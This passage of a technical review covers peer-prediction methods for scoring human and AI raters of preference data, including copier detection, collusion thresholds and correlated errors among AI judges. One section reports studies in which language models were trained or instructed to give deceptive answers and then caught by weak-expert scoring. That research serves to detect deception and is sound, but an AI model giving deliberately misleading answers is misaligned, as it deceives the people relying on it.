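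The example is flawed because a rater's own signal and AI label remain related even after the right answer is fixed, which the paper's model rules out. A simpler case supports the same conclusion. If raters learn almost nothing from reading a pair carefully, they earn almost nothing by reporting honestly. They will earn more by copying AI labels if those labels share any errors that the developer's own label doesn't capture.

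### Catching simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two collections of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, MultiPref, two ordinary raters and two experts answered each of the 10,461 preference questions on a five-point scale.

The researchers had five AI models, all now old, label everything three times. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and small versions of Gemma, Phi and Mistral. The researchers checked the conditions by using the repeated labels as stand-ins for the copiers' and the developer's labels. The strong conditions generally failed. Two answers from the same model shared errors that a third answer from that model did not predict.

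The weaker condition held when the developer and the copiers used the same model, except for GPT-4 on the preference questions. In that case, two sets of GPT-4 labels still shared more information than two humans' labels did (0.256 versus 0.225 on the paper's scale).

For the detection test, the researchers treated the original raters as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% submitted one AI model's labels, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% gave the most common answer nine times in ten. The researchers then calculated how well each method separated the remaining humans from the cheaters. These are the average AUCs on the preference questions:

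| Model that the cheaters copied | Correlated agreement | Dawid-Skene | Conditioned correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Mistral | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Phi | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

Conditioning made a large difference only against GPT-4. In the worst tenth of those trials, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, while the AUCs of correlated agreement and Dawid-Skene were 0.43 or lower, which is worse than guessing. Against the four weaker models, Dawid-Skene did as well as conditioning or better, probably because those models' preferences differed enough from people's for the copiers to stand out as unusual raters. But GPT-4's labels initially had more in common with an expert's than two experts' labels had with each other. Newer models probably resemble GPT-4 in this respect, so its row is the most relevant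 for a developer today.

Compared with its rivals, the method did best in the one case that violated its weaker condition. The violation concerned pairs of copiers, but at most a fifth of the simulated raters copied an AI model, so most of a copier's peers were people or other kinds of cheater. The result might not hold on a platform where 80% of workers use AI.

A developer can condition on AI labels after labelling only part of the dataset. With 15% of raters copying, conditioning on AI labels for half of the questions beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the tests. If the developer doesn't know which model the raters use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and keeping the lowest, because a copier should do badly on at least one of them.

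None of the simulated cheaters was trying to damage the model. A selective rater doesn't follow a naive strategy, so the weaker guarantee doesn't apply. In the illustrative project, the selective rater's conditioned score would be 0.12, compared with 0.15 for a careful rater. The proportional gap is the same as before, so conditioning doesn't make the selective rater easier to find.

The method also depends on people knowing something that the AI doesn't. If the AI in the project were right on 95% of pairs instead of 70%, a careful rater's conditioned score would fall from 0.15 to 0.03, which is about the size of the chance variation over 200 pairs. The developer could no longer tell careful raters from copiers, although the copied labels would be more accurate than the careful ones. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that on text-labelling tasks, AI models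 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, while crowd workers agreed with the annotators less. For tasks like these, a developer may prefer to use AI raters openly.

### Peer prediction among AI models

A developer who uses AI raters no longer has to worry about copying, but a model may give misleading answers, and there may be no stronger model to check it. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a weak model to score stronger ones. Several participant models answer the same question. The weak model, which the paper calls the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, first without any help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant who supplied the help receives

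$$\log P(\text{peer's answer} \mid \text{participant's answer}) - \log P(\text{peer's answer})$$

A participant scores highly if its answer helps an expert predict a peer's answer. The expert doesn't need to know which answer is right. Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium with the highest expected payoff if all the models share the same prior beliefs. If their beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for large and varied groups of models.

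In one experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of its lost accuracy even though the expert model had only 0.135 billion parameters.

Another experiment compared honest participants with copies of the same model instructed to give false but convincing answers. The scores separated the two better as the participants became larger relative to the expert, including when they were more than 100 times its size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on the participant's help, and a misleading answer harms its prediction more. When small models instead graded the answers directly, they did worse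 than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

The results varied by expert and by field. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as participants, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest participant higher on 80% of questions, but an expert with 3 billion did so on only 44%. Deceptive participants could also outscore honest ones when they made up at least half of the group. The correlation between scores and accuracy across subjects was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, and judgments about harm may be closer to the humanities. The deceptive models lied on every question, so they resembled inverting raters more than selective ones.

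Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use AI models as raters more directly. One model answers questions, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. Each judge's reports are scored with Kong's determinant score, and the judge repeatedly adjusts its behaviour to raise its score. The majority verdict then guides the model that answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, accuracy rose to 70.7%, versus 60.0% for the best alternative method. On a set of hard school science questions, it rose from 78.0% to 87.0%. All the models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

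The paper assumes the judges are conditionally independent because they run separately and process their inputs separately. But separate models can still have learned the same mistakes. One of the three judges was a Qwen model, another was a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, and the model they were judging was also Qwen. If the judges share a mistake, the score rewards them for reporting it.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

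Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that AI models share many of their errors, even when different companies made them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators, and calculated the correlation $\phi$ between the errors of each pair of models. The average was 0.39, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes among $k$ judges:

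$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The effective number of judges was similar, at 2.0, on a test in which the models chose the better of two responses.

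Shared errors at this level would badly distort peer prediction. If every rater in the illustrative project were an AI model that is right on 80% of pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39, two of them would agree on 80.5% of pairs instead of 68%. Their bonus-penalty score would rise from 0.18 to 0.305, although neither would be any more accurate. A person who never made a mistake would agree with each model only on the 80% of pairs that it gets right, and so would score 0.30, the lowest expected score in the pool.

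Statistical models of rater reliability don't solve the problem of shared errors. Kohli tried Dawid-Skene and an accuracy-weighted vote, and they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to these errors, even with access to the right answers. Dawid-Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent given the right answer, so it counts a shared mistake as several separate pieces of evidence for the wrong answer.

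Models also tend to make the same errors in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Each study defined an error in its own way, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but all of them are far from what independent errors would produce.

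The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or architecture. Choosing AI raters from different families may therefore help, but the benefit appears to be small.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

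$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

One study tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. For two raters who are each wrong on 20% of pairs, the same change in correlation would lower the rate of shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%, compared with 4% if the raters were independent. A developer choosing a second AI rater should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its family.

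Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. A developer could adapt this to preference pairs by showing each pair twice and reversing the order of the responses the second time. A rater who picks the first response both times has contradicted themselves. The check misses raters who are consistently wrong. In tests on the models' stated answers, after a correction for their tendency to say yes, it caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as both being right when there is no answer key.

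## How many coordinated raters can the methods withstand?

Colluding raters agree on their reports beforehand, unlike raters who agree too often because they consult the same AI model. How many colluding raters a method can withstand depends on what they want. Raters who collude for pay want higher scores and don't care which response wins. Others collude to change the data, so they want the worse response to win and may give up some pay for it. A developer can try to make collusion unprofitable for raters who want money, but has to outvote or identify those who want to change the data.

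### Colluding for pay

Under Miller and colleagues' forecast-based payments, colluders who all give the same answer gain when the program compares them with each other and lose when it compares them with honest raters. Collusion is therefore profitable only above a certain group size. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate that size. In its example, 100 raters judge the same item, and two-thirds of signals are "high". A rater who sees "high" expects 80% of the others to see it too, and one who sees "low" expects 60% of the others to see "low". Honest raters earn 0.627 points each on average. If 40 raters always report "high", each of them earns 0.682. A group needs at least 28 colluders to profit, or 45 if they refuse to lose money even when they see "low" themselves.

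Jurca and Faltings (2014), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, ask which kinds of collusion a payment rule can prevent. In their model, buyers report a good or bad experience with the same product, and each payment depends on the buyer's own report and the number of positive reports from the others. The obvious way to collude is for everyone to report the same thing, so their rule rewards near-unanimity instead. With four buyers, a positive report earns the main payment only if exactly two of the other three reports are positive. Buyers who all report "good" never receive it, but honest buyers sometimes do, because even a good product occasionally disappoints someone.

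What such rules can achieve depends on who colludes, whether the colluders all follow the same plan or take different roles, and whether they can share the money afterwards:

| Who colludes | Plan | Shared money | What a payment rule can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Same for all | No | Honesty is the only equilibrium in which everyone follows the same plan |
| Everyone | Different roles | No | Other equilibria always exist, but each can leave at least one colluder worse off than honesty would |
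| Everyone | Different roles | Yes | Nothing, because the group submits whatever earns the most in total |
| Some raters | Same for all | No | Honesty was the colluders' only equilibrium in simulations, but there is no general proof |
| Some raters | Different roles | No | Honesty can be the colluders' only equilibrium |
| Some raters | Different roles | Yes | Honesty can earn the group the most, even if only one rater is outside it |

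When everyone colludes, these results hold only if the colluders plan before they see the product. If they coordinate after seeing it, each knows what the others will report, and no payment rule can make honesty strictly better. Raters who chat while working on the same preference pairs could easily coordinate this way.

Sharing money is simplest when one person operates several accounts, which the black market in rater accounts makes possible. One honest outsider can be enough to deter such a person. Jurca and Faltings design the payments so that the accounts' reports together act as a forecast of the outsider's report, and the total payment follows a proper scoring rule. The operator then earns the most by reporting the accounts' observations truthfully. But the payments can be very large. In simulations, the average cost of deterring a single operator rose exponentially once that person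 controlled more than half of the reports.

A stricter aim is to make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do. This is impossible if more than half of the raters collude. In 5,000 simulated problems where colluders did not share money, this protection added almost nothing to the cost until about a third of the raters colluded, after which the cost rose quickly.

All of these rules assume that the developer knows how common each signal is and how many raters might collude. The extra pay for honesty must also exceed whatever the colluders gain elsewhere by lying, and the developer can't know how much a saboteur gains.

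Under the bonus-penalty score, giving the same answer throughout earns nothing, so colluders need a shared rule for varying their answers. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes workers who report one answer on odd-numbered tasks and the other on even-numbered ones. Numbering the tasks randomly for each worker prevents this, but colluders could instead base their answers on a feature of the prompt, such as its first letter.

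### Colluding to change the data

Suppose a fraction $c$ of the raters in the illustrative project always report the worse response, and the rest are careful. A colluder and a careful rater agree only when the careful rater errs, on 20% of pairs, so they score −0.30 against each other. Two colluders always agree and score 0.50. Averaged over a large pool, the bonus-penalty scores are

$$\text{careful: } 0.18(1-c) - 0.30c = 0.18 - 0.48c$$

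$$\text{colluder: } -0.30(1-c) + 0.50c = -0.30 + 0.80c$$

| Share of colluders | Careful rater's score | Colluder's score | How often the better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.18 | – | 80% |
| 10% | 0.13 | −0.22 | 72% |
| 20% | 0.08 | −0.14 | 64% |
| 30% | 0.04 | −0.06 | 56% |
| 37.5% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | −0.04 | 0.06 | 44% |

Colluders score higher than careful raters once they exceed 37.5% of the pool. They don't need a majority because careful raters' mistakes also count in their favour. At 37.5%, the average rater is right on exactly half of the pairs (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5), so a majority vote is also no better than a coin toss. Jagabathula and colleagues found the same limit for their soft penalties when adversaries all give the same answer.

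Colluders distort the data long before there are enough of them to make the scores fail. When 20% of raters are colluders, their negative scores still identify them, but the reward gap calculated from all the labels has already fallen from 1.39 to 0.58.

The limit is even lower in small groups, where chance matters more. If two of the five raters on a specialised subject collude, a careful rater's score averages −0.06 and a colluder's averages −0.10. Over 20 pairs, either score typically varies by about 0.04, which is as large as the gap between them.

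How large a group must be also depends on what its members submit:

| What the group submits | Score against a careful rater | Score against each other | Share needed to outscore careful raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite of each member's own signal | −0.18 | 0.18 | 50% |
| The worse response on every pair | −0.30 | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| The opposite of one careful leader's signal | −0.18 | 0.50 | 34.6% |
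| A varied list of answers, agreed without reading | 0 | 0.50 | 26.5% |

Saboteurs who invert their answers independently must make up half of the pool to defeat the methods. If they coordinate, fewer are enough, because random errors no longer make them disagree with each other. Colluders who only want money need the fewest members, because they don't systematically contradict careful raters.

### When perfect agreement becomes evidence

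The agreement that raises colluders' scores can also expose them. Two careful raters agree on 68% of pairs, so they have almost no chance of agreeing on all 200. Their chance of agreeing on all 20 pairs about harm is roughly 1 in 2,200, but 100 careful raters can be matched up in 4,950 ways, so a developer should expect about two such matches by chance. Agreement within a larger group is much better evidence, because the chance that any five of 100 careful raters agree with one another on all 20 pairs is below 2%.

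Colluders can disguise themselves by departing from the plan at random. If each does so on 20% of pairs, two colluders agree on 68% of pairs, just as two careful raters do. But they then score only 0.18 against each other and −0.18 against careful raters, so they lose the advantage their unusual agreement gave them and again need to make up half of the pool.

Excellent raters also agree with each other, so high agreement doesn't prove collusion. Two experts who are each right 99% of the time agree on 98% of pairs. Experts can be told apart from colluders by how often they agree with other raters. Each expert agrees with a careful rater on about 79% of pairs, while a colluder who is always wrong agrees with that rater on only 20%.

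Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of coordination than shared right answers. Two careful raters who work independently and are each right 80% of the time will both be right on 64% of pairs but both wrong on only 4%. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) uses this difference to calculate the probability that one worker's answers depend on another's. The method has no answer key, so it starts by treating the answers that won the vote as correct. If colluders control the vote, their wrong answers are treated as correct, and the careful raters seem to be the ones who share mistakes.

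### Tests borrowed from peer review

Researchers have studied group-level tests most closely in academic peer review, where collusion is a current concern. In July 2026, the AI conference AAAI reported evidence suggesting that reviewers had coordinated outside its platform to obtain each other's papers.

*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026) tests a suspected group by removing its reviews, then measuring how many of the group's own papers would no longer be accepted and how much the scores of outsiders' papers rise. It also checks whether reviewers disagree unusually strongly about the group's papers. It repeats the calculation for 200 random groups of the same size and flags the suspected group if fewer than 1% of the random groups have results as extreme.

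The researchers added simulated collusion to reviews of 2,594 papers from the 2021 ICLR conference. Groups of about 20 reviewers were often large enough for the three tests combined to detect them with near certainty. Detection failed when colluders approached half of the reviewers, because their behaviour then became the norm.

These results assume that the organisers already suspect a particular group. To find one, Rabinovitz and colleagues sorted 6,385 reviewers into 79 clusters by research interests and institution, then took the most suspicious clusters and added or removed one person at a time to make them look more suspicious. The broadest version of this search caught about 80% of colluders, but at best about 55% of the people it flagged were colluding. It flagged about 150 reviewers even when the ring was small, so with a ring of ten, at least 140 would be innocent. With larger rings,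 a stricter version was right about more than 90% of the people it flagged, but it caught only about 20% of the colluders.

Detectors can also mistake honest reviewers with similar expertise for colluders. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a conference with AI reviewers and looked for collusion in their requests for papers. One detector caught 16 of 18 colluders but flagged 89 reviewers in total, because people in the same field naturally want the same papers. A stricter test flagged about four reviewers on average, about three of whom were colluders, and missed the other colluders.

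In a real pool, an honest group with similar views would also stand out from 200 random groups. Rabinovitz and colleagues' low rate of false alarms does not rule this out, because they had matched reviews to reviewer profiles at random. Like-minded people in their data therefore had no reason to give similar scores.

A developer could adapt the removal test to preference data by measuring agreement among the remaining raters. With 20 always-wrong colluders and 80 careful raters, two random raters agree on about 54% of pairs. Removing the colluders raises agreement to 68%, whereas removing 20 random raters leaves it almost unchanged. But removing the 80 careful raters would raise agreement to 100%, so the developer also has to assume that the suspects are a minority.

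Some of the evidence available in peer review is missing from preference data. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys systems in which the people competing for a prize also judge each other. Investigators of these systems know who benefits from a vote. For example, employees competing for promotion give their colleagues lower grades, and entrepreneurs competing for loans favour friends and family. A preference rater owns neither response, so a developer can't check whether colluders promote their own work. If the developer assigns the pairs, there is also no record of which pairs the raters wanted to rate.

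Raters may also often agree without coordinating. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that shared working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction. A team that works the same long shift might therefore look coordinated.

### Keeping scores accurate in a "rowdy crowd"

A developer who can't identify the colluders may still want to protect everyone else's scores from them. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, distinguish honest raters, who tell the truth regardless of pay, from payment-seeking raters and adversarial ones. Adversarial raters may share their signals and submit anything they like. The mathematical model leaves out honest raters and assumes that everyone who isn't adversarial is payment-seeking.

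A naive method pays each rater the total-variation mutual information between their reports and those of a random peer. If 5% of raters are adversarial, the peer is adversarial about 5% of the time, and the payment can then be anything between 0 and 1. Collecting more preference pairs doesn't help, because it doesn't change the share of adversarial peers.

Schoenebeck and colleagues prove that the resulting error is at most about four times the adversarial share, apart from sampling error. In the illustrative project, if five of the 100 raters are adversaries, this limit is 0.20, which is above the 0.18 that two careful raters score. The theorem then no longer guarantees that careful work scores higher than answering without reading.

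Their improved method uses robust batch learning, which estimates a pattern from many batches of data when a few entire batches are corrupt:

1. For each peer, the developer takes a separate set of preference pairs and records how often each combination of the rater's and the peer's answers occurs. These records form one batch.
2. The learning algorithm looks for the pattern that the honest batches share. For a careful rater and careful peers, the two matching combinations each occur on 34% of pairs and the two opposite ones on 16%. An always-wrong colluder's batch would show 10% and 40% instead.
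3. The developer calculates the rater's mutual information from the estimated pattern.

Small batches differ from one another by chance, which makes a corrupt batch harder to detect. As the batches grow, the honest ones become nearly identical. The error is proportional to $\alpha/\sqrt{K}$, where $\alpha$ is the adversarial share and $K$ is the number of pairs per batch, so it approaches zero as $K$ grows.

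Each rater may need to judge many preference pairs, because each pair can go into only one batch. Spreading 200 pairs over 99 peers leaves only two per batch, and batches of 100 would require every rater to judge 9,900 pairs.

The guarantee is also proven only for pools in which fewer than one rater in 900 is adversarial, so a single adversary among 100 raters is nine times the limit. A second version, based on the Dawid-Skene model, tolerates at most a third as many. These limits come from the learning algorithm that Schoenebeck and colleagues borrowed, and a better algorithm would raise them. The method might also tolerate more adversaries in practice than has been proven.

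The guarantee protects the payments of raters who respond to money, but it doesn't identify which raters are adversarial. Total-variation mutual information measures how strongly raters' answers are related, whether they agree or disagree, so a colluder who is always wrong would score 0.30 among careful peers, compared with 0.18 for a careful rater. Schoenebeck and colleagues leave "how to detect and punish adversarial agents" to future work.

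### Estimating accuracy when almost half the pool colludes

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) proves a far higher tolerance by assuming more about the reliable raters. Out of $n$ raters, at least $n/2 + 2$ must be reliable, meaning each has a fixed error rate below one half on every task and errs independently of everyone else. The others may do anything, including collude perfectly. A pool of 100 can therefore contain 48 adversaries, but a pool of ten can contain only three, and a pool of five can't contain any.

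The method works out error rates from agreement rates. If raters $j$ and $k$ err independently, with error rates $\varepsilon_j$ and $\varepsilon_k$, and agree on a fraction $p_{jk}$ of pairs, then

$$2p_{jk} - 1 = (1 - 2\varepsilon_j)(1 - 2\varepsilon_k)$$

Three reliable raters provide three such equations, enough to find all three error rates. If each rater agrees with each of the others on 68% of pairs, the left side of each equation is 0.36, and each rater's error rate must be 20%. The developer can then compare any other rater with a reliable one. A colluder who is always wrong agrees with that reliable rater on 20% of pairs, and the formula correctly gives the colluder an error rate of 100%.

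However, the developer doesn't know which raters are reliable. If the developer started from three colluders who always agree, the same formula would give the colluders an error rate of 0% and the careful raters an error rate of 80%. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, as they do when a whole crowd swaps its labels. The algorithm chooses the explanation in which at least $n/2 + 2$ raters meet the conditions for being reliable.

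If at least 52 of 100 raters are reliable, only one explanation of the ratings is possible. Any two groups of 52 share at least four members, and three reliable raters are enough to determine everyone's error rate. This argument fails if only half of the pool is reliable, and Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case in which either half could be the accurate one.

The method also estimates how closely any two raters' errors are linked, which could help find selective colluders. Suppose the colluders rate 180 pairs carefully but always choose the worse response on the 20 pairs about harm, so that each is right on 72% of pairs overall. Two independent raters with that accuracy would agree on about 60% of pairs, but these colluders agree on 71%. A developer could see this excess without examining the harm pairs separately. The excess doesn't prove coordination, because selective raters who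 have never met, and honest raters with the same bias, would also agree more often than their accuracy predicts (on 68% of pairs rather than about 62%).

Reliable estimates may require a lot of data. The theorem guarantees only that the error in a rater's estimated accuracy shrinks with the fourth root of the error in the measured agreement rates. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 256 times as many preference pairs, although the method may do better than this worst case.

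### Why the reliable raters must still err independently

Kleindessner and Awasthi allow adversaries to coordinate in any way, but assume that reliable raters' errors are unrelated. The Dawid-Skene version of the rowdy-crowds method makes the same assumption about everyone who isn't adversarial. Ordinary differences in difficulty between pairs violate this assumption. If careful raters are right on 95% of easy pairs and 65% of hard ones, and half of the pairs are hard, they are right on 80% overall. Two such raters would agree on 68% of pairs if their errors were unrelated, but they actually agree on 72.5% because they tend to make mistakes on the same pairs.

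Kleindessner and Awasthi's formula would then put their accuracy at 83.5%. An overestimate of that size does little harm, and the formula would still estimate that a colluder who is always wrong is wrong about 95% of the time. The damage is much greater if the reliable majority all misjudge the same kind of pair, because the method would then treat the raters who disagreed with them as inaccurate.

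## What if most raters honestly share the same bias?

Every method described so far relies on a majority, or at least a large reliable group, to determine which answers are correct. Those raters can be honest and careful but still wrong. If most raters misjudge one kind of pair more often than not, agreement on those pairs tends to favor the wrong answer, even when their errors are independent given the right answer. If they respond to something irrelevant, such as a response's length or how much it flatters the user, their errors also become correlated.

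### Why the accurate raters look like saboteurs

Suppose 70% of the raters in the illustrative project sincerely prefer the fuller, more obliging response on the 20 pairs about harm, and are therefore right on 20% of them. The other raters are right on 80%. Two raters agree on 68% of the harm pairs if they are from the same group and 32% if they are from different groups.

The average rater is right on 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 38% of these pairs. The bonus-penalty scores are

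$$\text{biased majority: } \tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.2 - 1)(2 \times 0.38 - 1) = 0.072$$

$$\text{accurate minority: } \tfrac{1}{2}(2 \times 0.8 - 1)(2 \times 0.38 - 1) = -0.072$$

A developer who reads a negative score on the 20 pairs affected by the bias as a sign of inversion will accuse the raters who judged those pairs correctly. Accurate raters still score lower when all 200 pairs are scored together, averaging 0.155 compared with 0.169 for biased raters, because everyone does equally well on the other 180.

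Collecting more pairs makes the false accusation more convincing. With 20 harm pairs, the standard error of a rater's score is about 0.11, so an accurate rater could easily score above zero by luck. With 2,000 pairs, it is about 0.011, and the score of −0.072 is more than six standard errors below zero. Adding raters also makes the majority label wrong more often. The majority of five randomly chosen raters picks the better response on 28% of the harm pairs, while the majority of 100 picks it on about 0.1%.

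The raters' reports can't show whether the majority is biased, because a pool with a careful majority would produce the same reports. If 70% of the raters were careful and 30% inverted their answers, every agreement rate on the harm pairs would be the same as in the biased pool, and only the right answers would be swapped. In the biased pool, the Dawid-Skene algorithm would classify the minority as inverters and reverse their correct labels.

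The number of biased raters needed to reverse the direction depends on how strong their bias is. If they are right 20% of the time, as here, they must make up more than half of the pool, and if they are right 40% of the time, more than three-quarters.

### When raters respond to length or flattery

Raters who follow the same irrelevant feature do more damage because they agree on their mistakes. Flattery is a documented example. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's views.

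Suppose the 70% always choose the more flattering response on harm pairs, and that response is worse 80% of the time. Each of these raters is still right on 20% of the pairs, but any two of them now agree on every pair. Their average score rises from 0.072 to 0.296, while the accurate raters still score −0.072. The biased raters outscore the accurate ones once they make up about 35% of the pool. At that share, a majority vote would still usually pick the better response.

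Yet this kind of bias is easier to correct than independent errors, which have no such feature to sort by, if the developer suspects the right feature and can measure it. The developer can sort the pairs by whether the more flattering response came first or second and score raters within each group, much as conditioning on an AI label exposes copiers. Everyone who follows flattery then scores zero, while the accurate raters average about +0.035 and rank higher again.

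### Asking raters to predict one another

Another approach, Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (published in 2004), asks each person for an answer and a forecast of how others will answer. It rewards answers that are more common than the crowd predicted. According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers have applied it to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

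If $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who give answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of their forecasts of that share, then a person who gives answer $k$ and forecasts shares $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

The first term rewards a surprisingly common answer. The sum rewards an accurate forecast, and its highest possible value is zero.

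To see how this can help a minority, suppose raters label single responses, half of which are harmful. Only 40% of raters recognize a harmful response, and 10% mistakenly call a harmless one harmful. These percentages come from *Mechanisms for Making Accurate Decisions in Biased Crowds* (Riley, 2015), which uses them to describe biased judges at a debate. A majority vote among many raters would call every response harmless.

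Raters who know these rates make different forecasts depending on what they saw. Someone who thinks a response is harmful is right 80% of the time, and so expects 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of the others to say "harmful". Someone who thinks it is harmless still sees a 40% chance of harm and expects 22%. The results are:

| The response is | Share who say "harmful" | Average forecast of that share | Surprisingly common answer |
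|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40% | 27% | "Harmful" |
| Harmless | 10% | 23% | "Harmless" |

For a harmful response, the first term of the score is +0.42 if the rater says "harmful" and −0.20 if the rater says "harmless", although "harmless" is the more common answer.

In 2017 Prelec, Seung and McCoy used the same comparison to choose an answer instead of setting a payment. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks whichever answer is more common than people forecast. A developer could score raters against that answer instead of the majority's. Under Riley's percentages, with only three raters per response, a majority vote is right 66% of the time and the surprisingly popular rule is right about 76% of the time.

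The usual example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues give a version in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* in which 60% of people wrongly say yes and expect 90% of others to agree. The other 40% know the answer but also know that the mistake is common, so they expect 60% to say yes. The average forecast for "yes" is 78%, well above the actual 60%, so the rule picks "no".

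Hosseini and colleagues tested the idea on rankings, with 720 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers compared four countries by population, four films by box-office earnings or four paintings by auction price, and forecast how others would answer. On average, their answers and forecasts were each about as inaccurate as random guesses, but combining the two gave much better results. When workers ranked all four items and forecast the most common ranking, the combination recovered the true order more accurately than six conventional voting rules, even though those rules used three times as many responses. For picking only the top item, it beat all six on countries and films but not on paintings, the hardest subject.

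Forecasts take raters more time. In the test, workers forecast an order instead of percentages, and the researchers converted it into percentages with two settings tuned on 15 questions whose answers they knew, which gave the method some help. A developer could ask for a percentage directly, since each preference pair has only two answers, but forecasts would have to be very precise to detect rare knowledge. If three raters in 100 recognise a slur and call the response harmful, "harmful" is surprisingly popular when the other 97 expect 1% of raters to choose it, but not when they expect 5%.

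### When forecasts can beat the majority

Forecasts also give saboteurs another way to manipulate the result. A rater who wants the label "harmless" to win can submit it and forecast that everyone else will say "harmful", which makes "harmless" look surprisingly popular. If all raters care about the outcome and do this for their own side, the average forecast of support for an answer equals the share of raters who oppose it. Actual support then exceeds the forecast only if more than half of the raters support the answer, so the method reduces to majority rule.

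Riley proves that better design can't remove this problem. Suppose a rule treats the two answers alike, treats all raters alike, involves no randomness, and gives no reason to lie to raters who want their own opinion to win. If every forecast lies strictly between 0% and 100%, the rule must choose the majority's answer. Rules that involve chance can use forecasts to some extent, but the most accurate ones Riley found in a numerical search did not.

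Forecasts can still help if some raters are sincere. Riley's median prediction rule accepts an answer when

$$x + \lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - m\right) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $x$ is the share of raters who give that answer, $m$ is the median forecast of that share, and $\lambda$ sets how much the forecasts matter. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the harmful response in the example scores 0.40 + 0.8 × (0.50 − 0.22) = 0.62, so the rule correctly calls it harmful. A harmless one scores 0.32, and the rule rejects the label.

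In Riley's simulations with 50 sincere raters, a close variant that uses the median forecast of each camp was wrong 13.5% of the time, compared with 25% for the majority. A median-based rule still made 25% to 50% fewer mistakes than the majority when half the raters were strategic, but it gave the same answers as the majority when all of them were.

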